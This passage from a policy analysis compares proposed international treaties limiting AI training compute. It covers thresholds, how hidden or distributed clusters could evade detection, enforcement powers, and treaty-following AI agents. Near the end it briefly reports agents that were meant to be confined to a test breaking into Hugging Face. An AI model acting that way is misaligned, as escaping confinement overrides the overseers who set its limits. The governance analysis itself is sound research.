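Most of these problems also occur outside China. The US Commerce Secretary, for example, reportedly stalled action the president had approved against chip smuggling. If governments can't rely on each other's regulators, the plan needs foreign inspectors in Phase 0, so even its national stage requires a pooled enforcement power.

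### Keep the Future Human

Aguirre would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and running a model at more than 10^20 FLOP a second. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give an example of how governments could put these limits in place, starting with the United States alone. The United States would ask companies that are based there, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any training run above the limit. It would also warn other governments that it might lift the pause if they did not follow.

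Within about a year, American rules would require clusters capable of at least 10^18 FLOP a second, or about 1,000 H100s, to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the IAEA. Member countries would put the limits they agreed with the agency into law. Export controls would keep advanced hardware from countries that did not sign.

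The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but the example doesn't include a voting rule. The agency would have the power to bind states if it could act over a member's objection, but if every member had to agree, a government planning a larger model could block the change.

Aguirre leaves more to national law for systems below the cap. Developers would need their own government's approval before training a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. They would also be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been negligent.

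### The pause button and the conditional treaty

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that relies mainly on licensed chips like those described earlier. Each licence would cover a set amount of computation, and the issuing authority could refuse to renew it if the chip had moved to a prohibited country. The paper also proposes a worldwide chip registry, identity checks at cloud companies and production quotas.

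The paper lists more penalties than most proposals, including fines, the loss of production licences and coordinated sanctions, but is much less definite about who would impose them. A national regulator or a treaty body might issue licences, and a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN might set export rules. A national regulator could keep renewing the licences of its own country's companies, whereas a treaty body could shut down a country's chips against its government's will. As examples of who might set production quotas, the paper names the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but surprisingly not China, which makes its own AI chips.

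Licences in firmware could be ready within a year, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, but would be easy to tamper with. The more secure hardware needs several years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises this proposal and several others for depending on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory. Developers could exceed a compute threshold but would then have to accept audits of their models and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

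Leading companies might accept this more readily than a ban, but the auditors would have to be able to recognise a dangerous model. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because the tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

### Why the thresholds differ a thousandfold

The last column below uses the same assumptions about H100s as the earlier examples.

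| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Licensing, regulation or monitoring from (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | 32 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 32 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No figure | 320 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 32,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 32,000 |

The figure for the pause button is the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit of 10^25, and Koopmanschap also worked on the original pause button paper. But that paper's discussion of thresholds mentions 10^25 only as an example from other proposals, in which crossing it leads to closer scrutiny.

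The high and low limits are meant to stop different things. Scher and colleagues want to prevent further progress towards superintelligence, so they looked at what existing models could do and chose amounts of hardware that seemed safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. Aguirre wants to stop short of full AGI but leave room for powerful tools. His cap is more than 300 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. He accepts that it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and relies on liability and safety rules to handle those.

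The limits also reflect different expectations about how long they must last. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that now requires 10^27 FLOP would require only 10^24 after about 6.3 years. At the fastest rate, this would take 1.7 years. A limit of 10^27 FLOP could therefore be reasonable for a short pause but far too high for a long one.

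A lower limit requires more intrusive powers mainly because smaller clusters are easier to hide. Satellites can spot most data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s without any government's permission. A cluster that could reach 10^27 FLOP in a year is well above that size, though Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a determined state might still conceal it. The 32 chips needed for 10^24 FLOP would fill a fraction of a shipping container and have no distinctive cooling equipment. To find them, governments would need informers or inspectors who could enter ordinary buildings at short notice. Far more companies and private groups can afford 32 chips than 32,000, so domestic police would also have more people to watch.

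Aguirre argues that the narrow supply chain for chips makes intrusive surveillance unnecessary. That is plausible with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but his plan allows the agency to lower the limit, and the argument becomes less plausible each time it does.

Two plans with the same ban on training can leave different margins for error. *A Narrow Path* strictly limits processing speed to 10^19 FLOP a second, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP a second applies to running a model, and a cluster of that speed could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months if it switched to training.

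### The ranking

The rows below are ordered from the lightest to the heaviest power that states would pool. The second column lists any heavier power that a state would use on its own, but those powers do not affect the order.

| Proposal | Most intrusive power required | Who holds it | States that must join | Training ban (FLOP) | Answer to a non-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual sabotage (MAIM) | Sabotage or force | Each state | None | None | Sabotage |
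| Call for Control | Exchange information | A proposed institution | None named | None | None |
| Compute cap treaty | Exchange information; inspections still to be negotiated | Members, later an agency | Any two | 10^24 | None |
| Conditional treaty | Inspect developers and pause their work | A network of safety institutes | Those with developers above the threshold | None; audits above a threshold | Incentives to join |
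| Certification | Impose agreed penalties | Members, after a certifier's verdict | A few major countries | None | Import bans, perhaps no chips |
| Chips for Peace | Impose agreed penalties | A coalition | The United States and allies | None | No shared benefits or advanced chips |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Bind a state that objects | An agency | The United States, China and other makers of advanced chips | 10^27 | Export controls |
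| Pause button | Bind a state that objects | A treaty body, if it issues the licences | The main chip producers | 10^25 | Export controls and refused licences |
| MIRI's draft | Sabotage or force | Each state; a US–China council binds other members | The United States and China | 10^24 | No chips, then sanctions or force |
| MAGIC | Own the facilities | A consortium | All countries with frontier developers | A cap that exempts the consortium | Not specified |
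| *A Narrow Path* | Own the facilities | A single international body | All countries with frontier developers | 10^27 | No export controls listed |

The last entry relies on Koopmanschap and Barten, who list no export controls for *A Narrow Path*. Their list may be incomplete, because it omits the export controls in Aguirre's plan.

This ranking is a poor guide to how dangerous each proposal is. Mutual sabotage comes first because it creates no common authority, but it could end with one nuclear power bombing another's data centres. The MIRI draft pools less power than *A Narrow Path*, but its limit is a thousand times lower and it lets members attack a country that never signed.

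The powers would also take effect at different times. *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* both begin with national measures, but their place in the table reflects a final stage that governments might never reach. A government could support either plan's first stage while opposing the agency or joint project that comes later. The compute cap treaty would impose its full ban from the start but acquire most of its powers later, if at all.

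The table also doesn't show how many parties hold each power. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, an unfinished design, would let an international organisation and every member state monitor and halt dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. It would rank between the MIRI draft and MAGIC. No country could use a veto to protect its own violation, but any member could also halt a rival's lawful work. If each of 30 members had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 26 percent.

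### When a member breaks the limit

Several drafts specify little about what happens after a violation. The compute cap treaty provides for a report to the Security Council and negotiations, but no penalty. Aguirre's example also specifies no penalty for a signatory, though the hardware he proposes could stop computing. The pause button proposal includes penalties but doesn't settle who would impose them. MIRI's draft is the most specific, providing for inspectors, the power to pause a training run, sanctions and finally force.

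*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes two ways to enforce an agreement. Violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, as under other treaties. Or members might hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could stop a violator's work by withholding its key. Finke assumes that the second method is unavailable and that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

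Loss of reputation is a weak penalty when the gain from cheating is large. Suppose a government would gain 10 by cheating and lose only 1 in reputation if caught. By the earlier formula, the chance of detection would have to exceed 91 percent to deter it. If a draft treaty does not specify its penalties, other governments cannot make even a rough calculation of this kind.

The drafts also differ on how quickly a member may leave. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and the compute cap treaty requires six. Finke recommends four, so that a signatory could respond if an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up and began building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months.

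A short notice period for withdrawal helps a member that fears an outsider, but it gives the remaining members less time to respond if the departing country is the danger. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a country that kept a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run almost as soon as inspections ended. The notice period would therefore provide nearly all the warning, and only if the country gave notice.

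Governments must also decide who may raise the limit. Aguirre's agency could raise it if developers could offer something like a mathematical guarantee of safety, while the agency in the compute cap treaty would need compelling evidence. Finke found that none of eight earlier international agreements set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out what developers must show before the limit can rise. The members would then need to trust that organisation's judgement about safety as well as its inspectors, because if it raised the limit too soon, a training run could be dangerous without breaking any rule.

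## How the designs hold up as less computing power is needed

As algorithms improve, a limit on computing power has to fall to keep the same capability out of reach. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate each enforcement measure's "breaking point", the facility size below which it stops working. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two enforcement tasks, controlling monitored chips and tracking new ones.

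### Why the search fails first

Inspectors monitor declared chips one by one, so their methods work much the same whether the limit is 10^27 or 10^24 FLOP. With a lower limit, they have more facilities to watch and costs rise.

Tracking new chips also holds up fairly well. So few factories make advanced chips that governments could halt production as a last resort. But stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier when a violation needs fewer of them. Eventually a secret factory might make chips good enough for a violation, but it would be larger than the data centre that used them, so it would be easier to find.

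Smaller hidden sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more such buildings to check. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents occupies only about 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

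Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which inspectors could plausibly visit. Inspectors would need to visit them because, according to Scher and Thiergart, satellites probably can't tell AI data centres from other kinds. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s, and the United States alone has millions of businesses among which a load of that size would not stand out.

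Sales records cover more chips, including the 15.7 million out of 20.2 million that Epoch AI has traced to an owner. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. But identifying a chip's owner doesn't establish where the chip is. The data centres on Epoch's map held only an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

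### How reliable the estimates are

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is mostly reliable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much worse below that. They admit that this figure rests on a single satellite study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and an intelligence agency with better images might find smaller data centres.

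The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a cluster of 100,000 less likely to be hidden at sea than underground or in a disguised site on land. Seismic sensors can detect underground activity only from nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

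The analysis covers only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in home computers. It also leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's policing.

### Breakout time by cluster size

Suppose each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak speed at 16-bit precision. (The earlier examples assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which made the chips about two and a half times faster.) Ten thousand chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

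| H100-equivalents | Finding an unconcealed site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Reliable | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | No distinctive outward signs | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 16 | No distinctive outward signs | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

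Suppose governments took six months to find a hidden AI cluster and three more to stop it. They have often been slower than that. About four years passed between the exposure of Iran's undeclared nuclear sites and the first UN sanctions. Even if they acted that quickly on AI, a cluster that could reach the computing limit within nine months would finish its training run before they stopped it. That would take about 106 chips if the limit were 10^24 FLOP, 1,060 if it were 10^25 and 106,000 if it were 10^27.

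Only the last of these clusters is large enough for satellites to find reliably. Under the two lower limits, governments would depend on chip records, informers and inspections from the first day.

A low limit can be useful even if some people break it. If models became dangerous only at 10^27 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month but would need 79 years to train a dangerous model. The low limit would provide a wide safety margin, though better algorithms would keep narrowing it.

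### How long each limit might last

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress by looking for newer models that match an older model's capability with less training computation. Some estimates fall below the range of threefold to sixtyfold a year that Barnett cites. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of roughly 3,360-fold over ten years, or about 2.3-fold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year.

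The same study finds that the gains depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms might have brought only a twentyfold gain. Small hidden projects might therefore benefit less from progress than leading companies do. But this is not much reassurance, because even the strictest proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred million times higher.

A treaty might slow algorithmic progress. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) assumes that under MIRI's draft, which also restricts research, algorithmic efficiency would grow by 50 percent a year instead of tripling. The table below uses these two rates and the nine-month deadline to show how long each limit could keep falling before the smallest cluster able to break it in time became too small to find.

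| Starting limit | Smallest cluster that can break it in nine months | Years enforceable if searchers can find 10,000 chips | Years enforceable if searchers can find 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 106,000 chips | 2 to 6 | 6 to 17 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,060 chips | 0 | 2 to 6 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 106 chips | 0 | Almost 0 |

If algorithms improved sixtyfold a year, even the 10^27 limit would last only about seven months with satellites alone. That limit would have almost no margin from the start if a state could hide 100,000 chips. Better hardware also makes the search harder, because a site that draws 10 megawatts holds more computing power with each generation of chips.

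These figures depend heavily on the nine-month deadline. If governments could find and stop a cluster in three months, the smallest cluster that could finish before being stopped would be three times as large. If progress cuts the computing power needed to a third each year, searchers could enforce each limit for one year longer.

A very long secret run may not be worth starting, because someone who waits for better chips and algorithms can overtake it. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting, in years:

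T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

The three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Without a treaty, those factors are about 1.37, 3 and 3.5, so the longest worthwhile run takes about four and a half months. Under a treaty, Rahman assumes factors of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, so it takes about two years.

Research restrictions slow the fall in the computation a dangerous model needs, but they also make it worthwhile to keep a secret run going more than five times as long. On the assumptions above, sixteen chips would still need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single cluster just small enough to avoid registration under the MIRI draft poses little threat.

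The cost of monitoring could end an agreement before clusters become technically impossible to find. In Gan's illustrative model, halving that cost would extend a pause from about 19 months to 32, while doubling it would make the pause unsustainable from the start. Searching for ever smaller clusters would raise the cost.

### Training spread over many sites

All these calculations assume that a forbidden run happens at one site. Developers can now train a model at several sites by giving each its own copy and combining the results only occasionally. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many volunteers contribute computing power. Both could make a project harder to detect and shut down.

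Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed every threshold proposed so far by using sites that are each too small to require registration, although the cost would rise steeply for the largest models. Those thresholds include the ones in the draft treaty by Rahman's colleagues at MIRI.

The result for the lower thresholds seems fairly reliable, but the results for the higher ones depend on a lot of extrapolation. The largest published run using the main method took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the amount the draft would ban. Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended them to as many as 250 times that number. Above 10^26 FLOP, the exact figures are very uncertain.

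*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest training runs from their physical traces. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the leading models. The paper also cites Mueller's more sceptical view that AI computation is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

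Mueller's objection is strongest if ordinary computers become good enough for training. As long as training needs specialised AI chips, a developer who spreads it over many sites still has to obtain them, and needs more of them because splitting the work is less efficient. Kryś and colleagues therefore think export controls remain relevant. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip to remain useful when training is split among small clusters.

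Spreading out the work also means more people know about it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* predicts that a secret network would need tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one for setup and maintenance. Any of these technicians might reveal the network. A private company would have trouble keeping that many people quiet, but a state with a powerful security service might manage it.

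Rahman rates six possible countermeasures and recommends the last four.

| Measure | Effect on companies and private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitor internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Register chips and verify their location | High | Medium | Low |
| Reward and protect whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
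| Register clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Make challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

None of the six gets a high rating against a state. Most existing chips also can't be fitted with the technology to verify their location, so the gap would last until those chips wore out. The memory rule, Rahman's proposed amendment to the draft treaty, would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Inspectors who found one site would also have to trace the rest, because some newer methods let training continue after part of the network is lost.

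### Which designs weaken first

The compute cap treaty of 2023 is the weakest against hidden clusters, because its limit is very low and its members have yet to negotiate inspections. MIRI's draft sets the same limit, but its chip registration, challenge inspections and research restrictions would help for longer, especially against companies. These measures would do less against the United States and China, because both have vetoes.

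*Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* start with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which satellites could help enforce for a few years. After that, both plans would need better ways to find small clusters. A multinational project such as MAGIC would have the same problem, because owning the largest data centres doesn't reveal who else has chips.

Mutual sabotage would lose its obvious targets if training spread out. Supplier groups should weaken more slowly because they control chips before anyone can hide them, but they can't recall chips they have already sold. Their leverage would also shrink as older or more ordinary chips became good enough for forbidden work.

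Plan A, a 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats the agreement as temporary. The United States and China would move nearly all chips to data centres that both could audit, and spend the following years making advanced AI safe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

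If Epoch's count of 20.2 million is about right, that 1.5 percent is roughly 300,000 chips. If each matched an H100, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in about three months. Both estimates can be right, because a decisive advantage might take many experiments and training runs, whereas the limit forbids even one. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects. The authors also expect enforceable agreements between distrustful states to become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, so they want to finish the safety work within a decade or two.

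To make an agreement last longer, governments would have to search more places or restrict more research. More intrusive inspections could also make them less willing to stay in it. War on the Rocks points out that each additional form of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. A government might accept foreign inspectors in ten large data centres but refuse to let them search any laboratory or military base that could hold a hundred chips.

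## Which powers are necessary and how they can be kept narrow

Governments that want to limit AI without a world authority need to know which of the eight enforcement powers they can leave out. One way to find out is to imagine a regime with all eight, remove one at a time, and see which of the five defectors can then break the limit.

### Taking away one power at a time

The test doesn't count force as a substitute for a lighter power, because a government could bomb any data centre it wasn't allowed to inspect, and every other power would then look unnecessary. A great power might break the limit even if others had all eight powers, so the great-power column shows only whether, without a given power, they would lose a real chance of stopping it.

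"Yes" means the defector succeeds without the power in place. "Low limit" means it succeeds only if a violation needs too few chips for satellites to find.

| Power removed | Small host state | Rich state hiding chips | Supplier breaking ranks | Great power leaving | Private group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange information | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Low limit |
| Refuse supplies jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Low limit |
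| Inspect declared sites | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Make challenge inspections | No | Low limit | No | No | No |
| Impose agreed penalties | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |
| Bind a state that objects | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sabotage or use force | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No |
| Own the facilities | No | No | No | No | No |

Several of these answers are debatable. Suppliers would need to exchange information to shut out a small host state, even if they all refused to sell to non-parties, because chips also reach forbidden buyers through resellers in other countries. A supplier that sees only its own sales can't trace those resales.

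Trade penalties can't replace refusals to sell chips, because a penalty starts only after the chips have arrived. With new chips still coming in, the search for hidden ones would never end. Against a great power, refusals work too slowly to stop a training run on chips it already has, though they might keep it from replacing those chips.

Challenge inspections matter more as the limit falls. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include them. The other two, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both set their ban at 10^27 FLOP. This is consistent with the table, because a cluster that could break such a high limit within months is usually large enough for satellites to spot, unless a state conceals it well. Local police are responsible for a private group's cluster and can search a building without foreign inspectors, and if they refuse to look, their government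 is in effect hiding the chips.

Separate penalties may be unnecessary because refusing supplies is itself a penalty. If the Netherlands sold chipmaking machines to a forbidden buyer, Germany could withhold the mirrors that the Dutch company ASML needs to build them. Refusing supplies would work less well against China, which makes more of its own equipment, or against a rich state that already has all the chips it wants.

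The limit has to keep falling, but the treaty could achieve this without the power to bind a state that objects. It could lower the limit automatically and require unanimity only to stop the fall, so that no member could block a reduction alone. The snapback of sanctions on Iran uses the veto in the same way. If the limit fell by two-thirds a year, a ban at 10^27 FLOP would reach about 3.7 × 10^25 after three years. However, a schedule can't account for a sudden improvement in algorithms. If a member then objected to a faster reduction, the others could only tighten their own rules and change the terms on which they sold chips.

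Common ownership is unnecessary because inspectors who can't tell what a data centre is doing can have its electricity cut off instead. Force is harder to rule out because it is the only power that might quickly stop a government that expects a decisive advantage and ignores penalties, but using it could start a war and still fail to stop that government.

Even a high limit therefore requires three powers: exchanging information, refusing supplies and inspecting declared sites. Challenge inspections become necessary once small clusters are enough to violate the limit. Force matters mainly against a great power. No combination of the eight enforcement powers can reliably stop one, so a limit that includes the United States and China will last only while both still want it.

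### How few governments must agree

National governments can keep all three necessary powers. Suppliers can license exports under their own laws and tell each other which licences they have refused, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do. The United States and China can inspect each other's data centres, and the suppliers can make inspection a condition of selling chips to anyone else. Even challenge inspections could work this way, without forced entry, because a buyer that kept inspectors out would lose future chips and repairs.

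The governments must adopt the same limit, list of chips and conditions of sale. For the limit to cover every country, six governments would have to agree to these terms: the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. An agency would make the governments' findings more believable to others, but it would not need the power to give orders.

With only six governments, one that changes its mind can do a lot of damage, because each controls something the others can't quickly replace. Other members couldn't supply what was missing, so adding them would not solve this.

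### Deudney's mutual restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), offers a theory of how such an arrangement could work without a ruler. He begins with much the same question as the test above: "what kinds of political arrangements are necessary for security?" He answers that people are secure when something restrains violent power, and that they need protection from their own government as well as from foreign ones.

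*Bounding Power* distinguishes three kinds of order, according to a review by Inoguchi (2008). In anarchy, nobody has authority over the rest; in hierarchy, order comes from subordination; and in "negarchy", Deudney's own term, the parties restrain each other. One example of negarchy is the American Union from 1787 to 1861, whose states kept their own militias under a fairly weak federal government. In Deudney's view, nuclear weapons have made such restraint necessary worldwide. The result would be a kind of government without a world state's monopoly on force.

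The six-government arrangement has some of these features. Chinese and American inspectors would restrain companies in each other's countries, the Dutch could withhold machines from both, and no government could command the others. But the American Union is also a warning, because it broke down when eleven states tried to leave and the rest fought to keep them in.

Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that no arrangement like Deudney's could remain both thin and effective. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so a regime that had to keep every country disarmed would need the powers of a state. In 1946 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating was too weak. Craig also thinks only the United States could run the regime, so Russia and China would reject it. As long as they stayed outside, the regime would have to remain armed against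 them.

Deudney responds to fears of a world state by arguing that a government with no outsiders needs no army to defend against them. This argument doesn't apply to an AI limit that leaves some countries out. Inoguchi, who is more sympathetic, also finds it unclear how the world could reach such an order without much violence or hierarchy.

Craig's argument from concealment applies to AI to the extent that a dangerous project is easy to hide. The argument is fairly weak while such a project needs a data centre that satellites can find, but it gets stronger as the hardware shrinks past the breaking points discussed earlier. At that point, a thin design will either fail or need more powers. Its founders can at least decide in advance that it should end then unless every member agrees to replace it.

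### Whether narrow organisations stay narrow

A regime might also take on more work because organisations tend to grow. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks tested this on 76 international organisations between 1950 and 2010 in *A Theory of International Organization* (2019). They separated general-purpose organisations, whose founding documents leave their aims open, from task-specific ones, whose documents define a particular problem. Each year, they counted how many of 25 policy areas each organisation dealt with.

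From their founding to 2010, general-purpose organisations added 6.2 policy areas on average, while task-specific ones added only about one but gained members more than four times as fast. The European Union's contract is open-ended, because Article 352 of its treaty lets the member governments take measures for which the treaties provide no specific power, if they act unanimously and the European Parliament consents.

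These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a narrow contract keeps an organisation narrow, because governments that want a narrow organisation write a narrow contract and might have restrained the organisation anyway. The study also counts policy areas, not how deeply an organisation intervenes in each. The IAEA, for example, gained much wider access to countries under the Additional Protocol without leaving the nuclear field.

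Hooghe and colleagues expect a task-specific body to expand if its problem spreads into new areas, and AI is likely to be such a problem. As algorithms improved, inspectors could end up monitoring research and home computers, even though their organisation would still deal with a single policy area.

Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish pooling, in which governments decide jointly, from delegation, in which they hand decisions to an independent body. In their data on 72 organisations, task-specific organisations tend to pool more and general-purpose ones to delegate more. If a task-specific AI organisation followed this pattern, its member governments would be more likely to be outvoted by other members than to be bound by decisions its staff made.

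The Loop's *When international organisations grow, power spreads* reports that authority in 98 regional organisations between 1945 and 2016 became less concentrated as they took on more work, contrary to the researchers' expectations. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears a single powerful director. It is less relevant to a body whose two founding members each have a veto, because power could spread among its committees while both members kept full control.

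### Closed lists and expiry dates

The simplest safeguard is a list of powers that members can extend only by ratifying a new treaty. For AI, the list should also define what the powers apply to. A right to "monitor computing that could be dangerous" would cover more computing as algorithms improved, whereas a right to count specialised AI chips in clusters above a fixed size would not. The founders could exclude research and consumer hardware by name. They would have to accept that the limit might become ineffective before members agreed to extend the list.

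According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the UN's approach to climate change. Such a convention sets broad aims and leaves the details to later agreements, so it is close to the open-ended kind of contract. But it can also lead to a narrow treaty, as the framework convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol.

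With an expiry date, the powers continue only if governments choose to renew them. But a would-be defector also knows when enforcement is due to end, so members need to decide on renewal early enough to prepare in case it is refused. Governments may also use a temporary power because it is about to lapse, when they might otherwise have waited. Britain, France and Germany triggered the sanctions on Iran a few weeks before their right to do so was due to expire.

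### More than one key

Requiring several parties to approve an action makes abuse harder but can also block a justified response. Suppose inspectors want to shut down a data centre they suspect of breaking the limits, and each party asked to approve would agree 90 percent of the time if the suspicion were right and 10 percent if it were wrong.

| Approval needed from | Justified shutdowns approved | Mistaken shutdowns approved |
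|---|---|---|
| One party | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two parties | 81% | 1% |
| Any two of three parties | 97.2% | 2.8% |

A two-out-of-three rule does better than a single party in both respects, but only if the parties judge independently. Three close allies might all make the same mistake. The rule also lets two parties overrule the third, but the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto. They could apply the rule to other countries' data centres, but those countries would notice that they were being treated differently.

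### Rules carried out by machines

Checks built into chips can replace some of the officials who might abuse their position. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that licences in a chip's firmware reduce the need for inspectors. Reliable checks also let permitted work continue where inspectors would otherwise have to shut down a facility, which should make an agreement cheaper and more acceptable.

A chip can enforce only the rules in its software, but whoever can update the software can change the rules. A new version could forbid certain research or shut out certain users without any vote. Updates should therefore require signatures from both the state where the chips are located and the inspecting side, and both should be able to read the code before signing.

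*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a similar approach for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government's instructions unless they required it to break a designated treaty. It would refuse, for example, to start a training run above the limit. The article presents this as a way for states to make credible promises without opening all their activities to intrusive monitoring. This approach could become important if AI systems came to do most AI research.

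The agent would have to interpret the treaty. It could apply the ordinary international rules of interpretation, or the treaty could supply special rules and a tribunal to settle disputes. The article also favours treating an agent's actions as legally those of the state that deploys it, so that a government couldn't blame its software for a violation. A rival would still need to check that every relevant agent was treaty-following, since a government could give the forbidden work to an unrestricted agent. It could also give the work to people.

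The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves private agents for later work. It also depends on developers being able to make agents obey, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be confined to a test. For now, treaty-following agents are better suited to supplementing inspections than replacing them.

### Courts and the right to leave

A court could decide whether inspectors or members had gone beyond their powers. Scher and colleagues include a dispute process in their draft, partly to avoid unnecessary attacks on suspected projects. A small state whose chip deliveries had stopped would have good reason to want a neutral ruling. The United States or China could ignore such a ruling, so a court would protect smaller states mainly when the great powers saw some advantage in looking fair.

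The right to leave also restrains an organisation, because one that keeps adding demands may lose members. Leaving is dangerous only if a country has enough chips to break the limit. Countries without large clusters could therefore be allowed to leave at short notice, while others stayed under inspection until they had sold their chips or moved them abroad. This would give the most freedom to countries with the least computing power, which have little say in most of the designs.

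### Who would control the chips

A thin regime could give a few rich countries control over a technology that everybody wants, like the supplier cartels that developing countries have long complained about. China has made a similar complaint about the United States. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

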